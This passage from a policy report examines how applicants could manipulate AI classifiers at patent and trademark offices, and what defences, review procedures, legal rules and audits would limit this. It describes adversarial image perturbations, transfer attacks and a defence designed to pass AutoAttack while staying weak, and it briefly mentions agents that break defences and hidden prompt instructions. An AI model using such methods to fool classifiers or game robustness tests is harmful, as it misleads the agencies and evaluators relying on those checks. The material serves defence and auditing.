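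To cover the whole change with the same noise, the classifier would have to recognise the cat in 99.9% of the noisy copies. With σ at 0.5, about 94% would be enough, but the copies would be much harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. With σ at 0.25, ordinary accuracy was 67%, and they could certify correct labels at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. With σ at 0.5, ordinary accuracy was 57%, and they could certify correct labels at radius 1 for 37% of images.

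Later work improved the results by removing the added noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model to denoise images for an off-the-shelf classifier and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with ordinary accuracy of 82.8%. Diffusion purification, which uses the same kind of generator, failed under better attacks, but the proof in this method depends only on the vote shares, so better gradients cannot invalidate it.

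The method needed 10,000 noisy copies per image. If a trademark office did this for 250,000 images, it would run the classifier 2.5 billion times. At a hundredth of a second per run, one processor would need about 290 days, though the office could divide the work among many processors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times as fast by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation.

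#### Bounds built into the network

Other methods calculate how far the output can move. The simple puma classifier described earlier has a score of +0.50. If every pixel can change by up to 1/255, the score can move by at most 0.39, so it stays above zero and the label cannot change. At 2/255, the label is no longer guaranteed to hold. Interval bound propagation applies this reasoning layer by layer. In a deep network, the possible ranges tend to widen at every layer. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider the method infeasible for complex models or large images.

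Lipschitz networks limit how fast their output can change as the input changes. If the score can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, an input with a score of s keeps its classification within a radius of s/K. For the puma classifier, K is 1 and the score is 0.50, so the radius is 0.50. The method needs only one pass through the network per image, but developers have to build the network for it from the start.

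*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters. It certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier network. This is real progress, but an office could not use a classifier that gets most unaltered images wrong.

These percentages are not comparable with the 62.1% in the table above. A typical ImageNet classifier receives about 150,000 colour values. A change of 4/255 in each has an L2 length of about 6.1, six times the radius that Hu and colleagues certified. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers get the best certified per-pixel results by converting L2 guarantees. The conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of values, so a radius of 1 covers changes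 of only about two thirds of one brightness step in each value.

#### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues point out that an image can still get a certificate after someone has attacked it. If an applicant alters an image of a puma so strongly that the classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies "mountain", the software will certify "mountain". Their extreme example is a nearly useless classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% of the votes, so every input gets a certificate.

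If the certified radius around the filed image is 0.4, the office can rule out any change smaller than 0.4 as the cause of the label, because any original image within that distance would have received the same label. The applicant may still have made a larger change, and the label may be wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, since they reveal where small changes cannot work. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The guarantees normally exclude rotations and similar edits, and the software that produces them can contain errors. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

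### Why published defences failed

Most broken defences failed because their developers tested them with attacks made for undefended models, which could not deal with whatever the defence had added. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and they got around all seven. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen. By 2025, researchers had bypassed more than 50 defences from top conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

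In defensive distillation, an early defence, developers train a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. Carlini and Wagner broke this defence with a stronger attack. Sen and colleagues nevertheless proposed a modified version in 2023 to defend against FGSM, which is a weak test of a defence.

AutoAttack made testing much more consistent. When its creators applied it to more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But defences can be tailored to a standard test. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* how a defence can score well on AutoAttack while remaining weak.

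That defence gives the classifier a second, dummy version of every category. Developers train it to put ordinary cats in "cat" and attacked cats in "dummy cat", and the software then reports both as "cat". AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below some other score. The easiest way to do that is to raise "dummy cat", which changes nothing in the final answer. An attacker who wants a real error has to push both scores below that of another genuine category:

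max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) < highest score of any other category

When Yu and colleagues attacked both scores together, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.6% to 29.5%. The first figure was so misleading because the standard attack optimised the wrong objective, which can happen without anyone having to hide anything.

*RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. It also restricted defences that use randomness, because they are hard to test reliably, so an agency will find less evidence about them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests may invalidate any certification based on them, including under the robustness requirements of the EU AI Act.

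### Whether the problem is getting easier

Progress on the old benchmarks is slow but visible. The average accuracy of hardened ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, so making a model robust now sacrifices less accuracy. Yet Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved after a decade of work, and call it a "toy" problem compared with those that followed.

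"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that language models have made problems in adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so researchers can count its errors, but a language model produces free text, and someone has to judge whether an answer is wrong. There is often no limit on what an attacker may write, and companies change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

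Rando and colleagues also present the opposing views that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors and that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough in practice. They reply that these gains are mostly against average attacks, and that the worst attacks still work. Better average resistance is still worth having because most applicants are not experts, but an agency should also care about the worst attacks because a few well-funded applicants could hire an expert.

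An agency has reason to keep classification narrow, because a tool that chooses from 4,000 design codes is far easier to test than one that writes a free description of a logo. The agency loses this advantage if it uses a general vision-language model for both tasks and tests only whether the answers read well.

Automation could make evaluation cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can break published image defences on their own. Talluri reports early success rates of 75% against simplified versions of the defences and 13% against the researchers' original code. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the second figure is probably much higher now. An office could use such agents to test a defence before buying it, but an applicant could use them too. However, testing large models may remain too expensive for most outsiders, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires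 Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts.

### The suggestions of 2020

Engstrom and colleagues suggested in 2020 that agencies could resist gaming by using more complex models, changing them periodically and training them against adversaries. These measures can make a model harder to interpret, which matters when an agency has to explain its decisions.

Complexity alone has proved a poor defence. CLIP models are large and complex, yet very small changes to their inputs fooled them almost every time. Extra components may also mask the gradient, which makes a model look safer than it is. Size does seem to help when combined with adversarial training, since the top models on *RobustBench* are large. But an agency that adds complexity just to confuse applicants gains little protection and makes the model harder for its own staff to understand.

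Changing the classifier periodically makes an attacker's knowledge of it out of date. This works best against an attacker who has slowly learned the quirks of one version, and less well against transfer attacks, which do not depend on any particular version. Changes also make decisions harder to explain, since the same logo might get one code in March and another in June. The office would have to keep every old version to find out why.

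Adversarial training is the best supported of the three suggestions, and it may make a network only slightly harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that a network trained this way relies less on patterns that people cannot see, which could make its errors easier to understand. Its main drawbacks are that it takes more computing power and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Which defences suit an agency

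Patent and trademark offices use many rare categories, buy some of their models and update them often. These conditions rule out several defences that perform well on benchmarks.

| Defence | With a bought-in model | With many rare categories | After each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Only the supplier can do it | Likely to cost a lot of accuracy | Repeat the training |
| Simple input cleaning | Works | May erase fine details | Test again |
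| Detector | Usually works | Unusual images may cause false alarms | Reset the threshold |
| Smoothing with a denoiser | Works if the office can run it many times | Noise may hide rare features | Certify again |
| Lipschitz network | Needs a new model | Low accuracy | Repeat the training |

Simple cleaning of images before they reach the classifier is probably the best first defence. It needs few resources, works with any model, and weakens the transfer attacks that an applicant could realistically prepare. The office should train or adjust the classifier on cleaned images where it can, to reduce the accuracy lost to cleaning. It should not rely on cleaning to stop an expert who knows the cleaning steps.

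Smoothing is too slow to run on every application, but an office could reserve it for the few cases where a wrong label would matter most. A missing certificate would be a reason to look at the picture, but not evidence of an attack, because many ordinary images also fail to get one.

Adversarial training becomes more practical if the office hardens only a small classifier for broad categories, which would each have many more training images than a detailed code, and leaves the thousands of detailed codes to an ordinary classifier. If the detailed classifier codes a puma as a mountain and the hardened one codes it as an animal, the disagreement reveals the problem. Nobody appears to have tested this on trademark images, and it would miss a puma disguised as a dog, since both are animals. But it would catch many of the errors that send an examining attorney to the wrong part of the register,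 and it would keep working when the supplier updates the detailed classifier.

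## Rules and procedures that limit the effect of manipulation

No technical defence stops every altered image, so an agency also needs procedures that catch a wrong label or limit the harm it does. Many of these also correct ordinary errors, which are far more common than manipulation.

### What a human reviewer can catch

A small perturbation changes the classifier's output but not what people see. If an altered puma logo gets the code for a mountain range, anyone who sees the logo next to the words "mountain range" can tell the code is wrong, even without suspecting an attack. Forged photographs and morphs are harder to catch this way because they fool people too.

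The reviewer has to see the picture and the label together. An examining attorney who sees only the search results from the wrong code would have to notice that an earlier mark is missing, which is much harder.

*Toward a Non-Dispositive, Human-First Agenda for Public Sector AI* (Ma, 2022) argues that people control patent classification because at least one examiner sees each classification and can correct it. Ma, then the USPTO's director of emerging technology, wrote in a personal capacity. The argument is weaker against manipulation, because the examiner who sees the classification may be the one the applicant wanted.

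Reviewers are also prone to automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an image, saw an AI tool's recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%.

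These rates probably understate the risk for an agency. The participants formed their own opinion before seeing the machine's, whereas an official usually sees the machine's label first. The experiment also did not measure how often people overlook something because the machine failed to mention it. An agency could copy the experiment's order by asking reviewers what a logo shows before revealing the tool's code.

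The work needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI tool had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

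Patent examiners who want to dispute a C* mark have to fill in a form giving their reasons. They would probably report more suspicious labels if they could do it with a button and someone else were responsible for fixing the label. At the US Social Security Administration, 35% of adjudicators in a survey cited by Engstrom and colleagues said they had no way to submit feedback on a tool that flags possible errors in draft disability decisions.

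*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further conditions for useful oversight. Reviewers should practise on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, see how confident it is, and know that they may override it. Overriding it should not hurt their careers when managers measure how many cases they finish. This condition is hard to meet for examiners with quotas, unless the office credits them for time spent on disputed labels. Showing confidence scores would help with close results, but a strong attack can make a classifier very confident in a wrong answer.

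Examiners' expertise also helps limit the effect of manipulation. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied patent searches, including the problem of applicants who strategically leave out information the machine needs. The machine favoured earlier documents whose wording resembled the claims, and finding the most relevant ones took expertise in the field. Misdirecting an application therefore does extra damage when it takes the application away from an examiner who knows the field well enough to correct the search.

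### Comparing the application with other evidence

An applicant who alters one part of an application may leave another part that contradicts it. If a trademark applicant describes a logo as a leaping puma and the classification tool codes the image as a mountain, software can flag the mismatch. The applicant could avoid this with a vaguer description, but an examining attorney can ask for a more specific one.

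This check fails if the same model produces both the code and the description. If the applicant used the USPTO's description generator, for example, an altered logo could cause it to produce a description that matches the wrong code. The office should compare the code with a description that a person wrote, or with the output of an unrelated model.

A patent office could similarly compare the subject suggested by the drawings with the one suggested by the claims. An applicant can change both, but rewording the claims may change what the patent protects. Offices could also compare a new filing with the applicant's past ones. If a company that has registered several versions of a puma logo files a logo that the tool codes as a mountain, a person should review it.

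Most mismatches would be ordinary errors, but checking them need not take long. If the code and the description disagreed for 5% of 250,000 trademark filings, staff would have 12,500 logos to check. At one minute each, this would take one person about 208 hours, or a little over five weeks. A mismatch is much quicker to resolve than a suspected morph, because the official only has to look at the picture and correct the code.

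The best comparison is with something the applicant does not control, such as satellite images of a meadow or another patent office's own classification of the same invention.

### Making a wrong label matter less

Technical defences make a label harder to manipulate, and human review makes a wrong label more likely to be corrected. An agency can also narrow the difference in how leniently two units treat the same application. In the earlier estimate, a 10-point difference gave the applicant about 4 points. Halving the difference to 5 points would reduce the gain to about 2, whether the applicant altered pixels or chose words carefully.

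Treating similar applications consistently across units would also help honest inventors whose applications go to a strict unit. Engstrom and colleagues describe a Social Security Administration tool that groups similar cases, which could help adjudicators treat them more consistently. A patent office could use such groups to find similar applications that units treated differently, then have examiners from those units discuss them. The law may justify treating some types of invention differently, but treatment should not depend on which unit receives the application.

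Bambauer and Zarsky point out that an agency can also pool people, treating everyone in a group alike instead of judging them individually. The US diversity visa lottery, for example, picks winners at random among applicants from the same country. A patent office can't grant patents by lottery, but it could choose each application's examiner at random from several related units. Applicants could still steer an application to those units, but not to their most lenient examiner. But some applications would go to an examiner who knows the subject less well.

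#### Random second assignment

An office could also send a random share of applications to a second examiner who is chosen without using the classifier's label. This review does little to discourage manipulation if the second examiner only corrects the label. With a share of 5%, the expected gain falls only from 4.2 points to about 4.0, even if the second examiner catches every wrong label.

It works better with a penalty. Let G be the value of successful manipulation to the applicant, L the loss from getting caught and q the probability of getting caught. Manipulation stops paying when

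q × L > (1 − q) × G, or q > G / (G + L)

If L is 20 times G, q has to exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 5% of applications get a second examiner, that examiner would have to recognise about 95% of the manipulated applications they review. If L is 50 times G, recognising about 39% is enough. Examiners may not reach even 39%, because they have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary error. The second assignments would at least provide data for an audit.

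### Penalties

Penalties work only if agencies detect violations, and Engstrom and colleagues warn that good detection can be expensive and difficult. The USPTO's sanctions against trademark filers illustrate this, even though those cases left plenty of evidence.

According to the USPTO's *Administrative sanctions process*, when the office finds signs that a filer has broken its rules, it may suspend the affected applications while it investigates. It can then issue a show-cause order, in which it sets out the violations and asks the filer to explain why the office should not impose sanctions.

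In August 2025, the USPTO sanctioned Seller Growth, a foreign filing firm that had misused lawyers' credentials, faked signatures and submitted fake specimens. Nearly all of the 52,000 trademark applications and registrations that the office removed in fiscal year 2025 were connected to the firm. The USPTO had issued its first show-cause order to Seller Growth in September 2022, according to Mondaq, so the case took almost three years.

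In January 2026, the office threatened to sanction another firm over more than 19,000 submissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026). That order also concerned the misuse of US lawyers' names and signatures. Investigators can check for such misuse by asking the lawyers, but with a perturbed logo they have no witness to ask and often no original to compare it with.

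#### Is an altered pixel a false statement?

US law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the federal government, or to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A perturbed puma logo still shows a puma, so a human reader would see nothing false in it. Concealment fits better, but a prosecutor would have to say what the applicant concealed, since the puma is visible. The best answer is probably that the applicant concealed the alteration, which is material because the code affects the search. No court appears to have decided the question.

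The duty of candour in patent applications is also poorly suited to manipulation, because it mainly requires applicants to disclose what they know that could affect whether they deserve a patent, such as an earlier invention. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the US appeals court for patent cases made it harder to cancel a patent for breaching this duty. A challenger must generally prove that the applicant intended to deceive the patent office and that the office would have refused the claim had it known the truth. The court made an exception to the second requirement for serious misconduct, such as filing a false sworn statement. A challenger could argue that secretly manipulating the office's software is just as serious.

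The office's own rules are probably the easiest to apply. In its 2025 *Final Order for Sanctions* against the filing firm Stelcore, the office relied on 37 C.F.R. § 11.18, which covers papers filed in both patent and trademark cases. Under this rule, anyone who files a paper certifies that they are not doing so for an improper purpose, and trying to make the office's software misclassify an application plausibly counts as one. The office could remove the doubt by explicitly banning changes made to cause such errors. The ban should cover only changes made with that intent, because people also compress, crop and retouch pictures for ordinary reasons.

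#### Is fooling a classifier unauthorised access?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers accessing a computer without permission and intentionally damaging one. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, found it unclear whether the law covers deceiving a classifier. Their examples include someone who defaces a stop sign so that a driverless car classifies it as a speed limit sign, and a shoplifter who wears make-up so that a face recognition system misidentifies them as someone else. A court might want to punish the first as hacking because it endangers lives, but would then struggle to explain why the second isn't hacking too.

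In one case, a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a poker machine declare him the winner. The court did not treat this as hacking, because he had not bypassed any security. An applicant who uploads an altered logo through the office's ordinary form is in much the same position.

When Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues published *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* in 2020, appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of use could count as unauthorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought evasion was unlikely to break the law on either reading, because the attacker bypasses no barrier and the system keeps working. Poisoning carries more legal risk, because corrupting a model probably counts as damage.

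In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, asking whether a person got past a closed "gate" to reach information. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that hidden instructions in a document do not get past a gate, because the writer puts them in their own text and the AI system has permission to read it. Khanna would expand the law and make organisations that use such systems responsible for reasonable protection.

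*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that getting around restrictions built into an AI system can be unauthorised access. Its examples involve users who make a model produce forbidden content, such as malicious code. The argument is weak for a trademark applicant who gets a wrong classification code, because the applicant obtains no restricted information. It would be stronger against someone whose hidden text made an agency's model reveal another applicant's confidential file.

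Extending the law to every case in which someone deceives a classifier would also discourage useful research. Calo and colleagues note that the law has no exception for researchers who test systems for weaknesses. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that terms of use are more likely to deter honest researchers than criminals. An agency that wants outsiders to test its classifier should give them written permission.

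### Secrecy and disclosure

An agency might try to prevent manipulation by keeping its model secret. Engstrom and colleagues think this can be justified for enforcement tools, because people who know what a tool looks for can evade it. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to US government records, has an exemption for law enforcement. Engstrom and colleagues think this exemption probably covers the past investigations that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses to train its tools. A tool for detecting fake trademark specimens might qualify too, but the case for exempting one that sorts ordinary patent applications is much weaker.

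People affected by a model need information to challenge it. SyRI, a Dutch government system, compared records about people to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The government said the model gave points for risk indicators and flagged people whose total passed a threshold. It refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion. But it could not check how the model worked or whether safeguards against discrimination were adequate, and people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report they might not know about. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the court was not persuaded that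 the authorities had to hide the risk model. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case.

The judgment does not ban secret models in general. The court also considered how much personal data SyRI could use, which covered 17 broad categories. Its reasoning would apply more directly to a benefits agency that scores claimants than to a tool that codes logos, which needs hardly any private information.

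Secrecy protects a points system like SyRI better than it protects an image classifier, but points systems are also the kind that people most need to be able to challenge. An applicant can develop an attack on public image classifiers and use it against the agency's, so hiding the agency's model gives limited protection. SyRI has no such public substitute. One example of suspicious behaviour in the Dutch legislative record was renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. Someone who knew this could register the vehicles in a relative's name.

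An agency could publish what a label is used for, which data the classifier receives, how often it is wrong and how to contest a result. It could withhold the model's parameters and the details of its defences from the public but show them to courts and independent auditors. Engstrom and colleagues caution that access alone may not help judges who lack the technical knowledge to use it. They also suggest that full disclosure may make sense for disability benefits, where mistakes can be very harmful and they expect less gaming.

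### Leaving a step to people

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that an agency should sometimes "create no algorithm at all", especially if it would start an expensive contest with applicants without improving decisions. Ma objects more strongly to software that grants or refuses patents without human involvement. Such software might match 90% of past decisions by learning which words and diagrams often appear in rejected applications, but it would not be applying the law. Patent attorneys would soon discover the "magic incantations" that produce an approval.

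Ma still supports software that suggests classifications or finds earlier inventions, as long as experts make the decisions. This division seems sensible for trademarks. Coding by hand was slow, and a person can spot many wrong codes at a glance, so giving up automatic coding would sacrifice a lot to prevent a few attacks. Letting software approve specimens without review is much riskier, because a forger would need to fool only the software.

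### Manipulation as protest or self-protection

Some people deceive classifiers for reasons other than cheating. Albert, Penney and colleagues point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Photographers can alter pictures of demonstrations so that software does not identify the people in them. Stronger defences against deception could help a repressive government defeat such measures, or push it toward more intrusive methods, such as identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Bambauer and Zarsky see some gaming as an exercise of autonomy because it gives people some control over how others judge them.

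These arguments do little to justify a company hiding a copied logo from a trademark search, because the company chose to apply for a legal right and the deception harms other businesses. The arguments make a stronger case for someone who needs a benefit and faces a secret risk score with no practical way to challenge it. Even then, a right to see and contest the score would be better than manipulation, which helps only those who know how to do it.

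Applicants can also submit protectively altered photographs without intending to manipulate the agency's algorithm. Someone might use a tool that protects personal photographs from AI editing, then submit one of them with an application months later. An official who detects the alteration should first ask for an unaltered photograph, and suspect fraud only if there is other evidence.

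## Auditing a classifier for manipulation

An agency can have technical defences and review procedures without knowing whether they work on its own applications. To find out, auditors have to attack the classifier, check a sample of real applications and trace wrong labels to the decisions they affected. A supplier's accuracy figure is little help, because suppliers usually measure accuracy on unaltered inputs. Auditors should be people who did not build the classifier and do not rely on it to meet their own targets.

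### Mapping the labels and stating the threat

Auditors first list every label that the agency's software assigns or checks, and find out how officials use each one. Some labels are easy to overlook because they seem clerical, such as the codes applicants put on the documents they file with the USPTO. In its June 2025 presentation, the office described a tool that checks these codes and either accepts them or suggests others. It expected the tool to review about 18 million documents a year. If staff use the code to decide who reads a document and when, a wrong code could delay the document or cause staff to miss it.

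For each label, the auditors note who would gain if it were wrong, whether anyone sees it next to the application, and when it becomes too late to correct. They can then start with the labels that are valuable to applicants and that nobody checks.

Next, the auditors write a threat model specific enough to test. A trademark office might assume that an applicant can use public image models and tries 20 altered logos in the public image search. The applicant may change each colour value by up to 16/255, or crop and tilt the picture, as long as customers would still recognise the logo. The attack succeeds if an earlier, similar mark drops out of the first 100 results the examining attorney sees. With this definition, the auditors don't count wrong codes that make no difference to the search.

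### Attacking a copy of the system

The auditors should attack a copy of the system, because test filings in the live one would end up in a public register that other people search. The copy has to include every step before and after the model, such as resizing, compression and the threshold for assigning a code. Otherwise the auditors might report an attack that the office's file conversion would have blocked.

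Auditors can begin with crops, tilts and blurring, which any applicant could try, and then use public models to prepare transfer attacks. Finally, they should try an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the system, to learn the worst case. If random noise of the same size as the attack's changes causes nearly as many errors, the classifier is fragile in general and will also misread many honest applications.

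Suppose the auditors test 200 logos. Each resembles an earlier mark that an ordinary search finds.

| Result | Logos |
|---|---|
| Coded correctly before the attack | 180 |
| Still coded correctly after the attack | 63 |
| Correct code lost, and earlier mark missing from the search | 30 |

Robust accuracy is 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. The attack changed 117 of the 180 correct codes (65%) but hid the earlier mark in only 30 cases (17%). An office that reported only the 65% would exaggerate the harm. To measure the last row fairly, examining attorneys have to run their usual searches without knowing which logos the auditors altered.

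A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. If 300 attempts all fail, the auditors can be 95% confident that this attack works on fewer than about 1% of similar logos. They have learned much less about other attacks, so they should report which attacks they tried, how much they knew about the model and how long they spent.

### How many real applications to check

Attacking a copy shows what an applicant could do. To find out whether anyone has done it, the auditors need a random sample of real applications. If a share p of all applications is manipulated and reviewers recognise every case, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

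1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 application in 1,000 is manipulated. The chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditors have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If reviewers recognise only half of the manipulated files they see, they detect about 1 in every 2,000 files reviewed and need a sample of about 6,000. The table gives approximate sample sizes for the same 95% chance.

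| Share manipulated | Reviewers spot all | Reviewers spot half | Reviewers spot one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

The largest figure exceeds the 250,000 trademark applications that the USPTO said Class ACT had analysed by summer 2026. If 1 in 10,000 of those applications were manipulated, there would be 25 to find. Reviewers with a 10% chance of spotting each one would have a 93% chance of catching at least one, even if they checked every application.

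Reviewers will recognise more cases if they look for wrong codes instead of altered pixels. Auditors can estimate what share they recognise by secretly adding their own altered files to the sample. If reviewers flag 20 of 40 planted files, the share is about half, though real attackers may be better or worse at hiding their changes.

One detected case proves that manipulation happens but is weak evidence of how often it happens. If reviewers recognise every case and find three in a sample of 3,000 applications, the true number among 250,000 could plausibly be from about 50 to 730. If they find none, the true number could still be as high as about 250.

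#### Looking where manipulation is likely

Auditors can find cases with far less work by checking suspicious files first. In the earlier example, the code and the written description disagreed for 12,500 of 250,000 trademark applications. If 250 applications are manipulated and 200 of them are in that group, the rate there is 1.6%, and a random sample of about 190 from the group has a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers spot only half of the manipulated applications they check, they need a sample of about 370 for the same chance of detecting one.

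This sample of suspicious files can't replace the random sample, because it will never include the 50 manipulated applications whose descriptions match the wrong code. It is also a poor guide to the overall rate of manipulation. An office with limited staff could spend most of its review time on suspicious files and the rest on a random sample. When reviewers find a manipulated file, they should check the same filer's other applications, since anyone who has worked out a successful method has a reason to reuse it.

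### Separating manipulation from ordinary error

Auditors need correct labels to compare with the classifier's. Two experts should label each sampled application without seeing the classifier's label or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. If the first two experts disagree about 12% of applications, many of the classifier's apparent errors may be borderline cases.

An agency's quality ratings of its supplier are not a safe substitute for an audit. In its 2023 audit of patent classification, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the patent office had rated both contractors "very good" for quality in 2021, although their error rates were well above the contractual limit.

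Even with good labels, the total error rate is little help in detecting manipulation, because ordinary errors are so common. At the better contractor's error rate of 19%, a sample of 3,000 patent applications would contain about 570 wrong labels. That number would typically vary by about 20 by chance, so three manipulated applications would not stand out.

#### Do the errors favour the applicant?

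Ordinary errors hurt some applicants and help others, whereas manipulated ones should nearly all help. Auditors should therefore record whether each wrong label led to a more lenient unit, a less thorough search or less scrutiny. Suppose half of all ordinary errors favour the applicant. Of 570 ordinary errors, about 285 would do so, give or take 12. If 60 of the 570 came from manipulation, the expected number would be

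510 × 0.5 + 60 = 315

A surplus of 30 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples, so the auditors would have good reason to investigate. But 60 in 3,000 is a rate of 1 in 50 applications. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected surplus would be less than two, which is too small for the test to detect.

The test is much more sensitive when applied to a single filer who manipulates often. Suppose one firm's applications contain 40 wrong labels, and 32 of them favour the client. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 11,000 times. An auditor who tested 1,000 firms would still have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one such result by luck, so the result justifies investigating the firm further but not accusing it.

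Even without manipulation, the share of errors that move applications to a more lenient unit may not be half. If a strict unit is small and surrounded by lenient ones, most random errors will move its applications somewhere more lenient. Auditors can find the normal share by running the classifier on applications filed before it existed, since those applicants could not have targeted it.

Complaints can also distort the result, because they mostly lead to the correction of errors that harm applicants. The remaining errors will tend to favour applicants even if nobody cheats. Auditors should therefore use the label the classifier first assigned.

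Targeted drafting can also produce a surplus of favourable errors, without any altered image. To check a suspicious image, the auditors can run the classifier again on a slightly cropped or filtered copy. If the label changes, the image deserves a closer look. However, many unmanipulated images are also close to a boundary, and strong perturbations often survive such edits. Asking the filer for the original design file and comparing it with the submitted image would help more.

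### Reporting what changed

The auditors should report wrong labels, misdirected applications and changed decisions separately, because only some wrong labels affect who examines an application, and fewer still affect the decision. To check whether the decision would have been different, a second examiner can examine the application under the correct label without knowing the first decision. This is expensive, so an office might do it only for a random sample of the misdirected applications.

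The agency then has to correct the affected files and any later decisions that relied on a search with the wrong code. After it fixes the classifier, the auditors should repeat the attacks that worked and try at least one new one, since a supplier can easily tune a model to pass a known test. They should do the same after major updates. The agency can publish the results but should keep the successful altered files private.

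### What public auditors have examined

In April 2025 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the patent office manages its AI tools. The patent office had six in use when the audit began in March 2024. The auditors examined two of them, the CPC tool and a tool that helps examiners search for earlier inventions, and judged the patent office against six practices from a US Government Accountability Office framework.

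The patent office had no AI-specific risk management plan. It relied on its "authority to operate", an approval that every IT system needs before staff can use it. That process covers cybersecurity and privacy but leaves out many risks specific to AI. For example, an applicant can submit an altered drawing through the ordinary form, without stealing a password or exposing personal data, so every security control can work properly while the classifier mislabels it.

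The office also had no clear way to tell whether the tools worked. An early plan for the CPC tool defined success as "less than X% of the documents require a C* challenge", but the office never replaced the X with a number. For the search tool, the office counted how many examiners used it but not whether their searches improved. By July 2024, it had spent about $6.7 million on the CPC tool and $71.5 million on the search tool. Among surveyed examiners who had used the search features, 40% were satisfied with one and 36% with the other, though few examiners answered the survey.

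These findings concern general management, but they also matter for manipulation, because an office that does not know how many C* challenges are normal won't notice an unusual increase in one field. The auditors also found that the office had not consulted examiners before developing either tool, although examiners are the people most likely to recognise a misdirected application. The office had told the public little about the CPC tool, and it could not show how the technical specifications of either tool followed from its goals.

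The patent office agreed with all five recommendations but called its practices "among the most robust in the federal government". Its risk council had scored every AI-related entry in the risk register as low severity in December 2024. The office did not say whether any of those entries covered manipulation by applicants, or what tests supported the scores.

As of March 2026, two of the five recommendations were still open, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They were to set measurable objectives for the two tools and to involve users and the public earlier. The report no longer listed the recommendations to write and apply an AI-specific risk plan, so the patent office has presumably satisfied the auditors on those, though this doesn't show that the plan covers altered applications. As of spring 2026, the Inspector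 General listed no newer audit of the patent office's AI tools, so Class ACT, which came later, had not had a comparable public review.

#### A Dutch comparison

The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms from different agencies against one framework for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The framework covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

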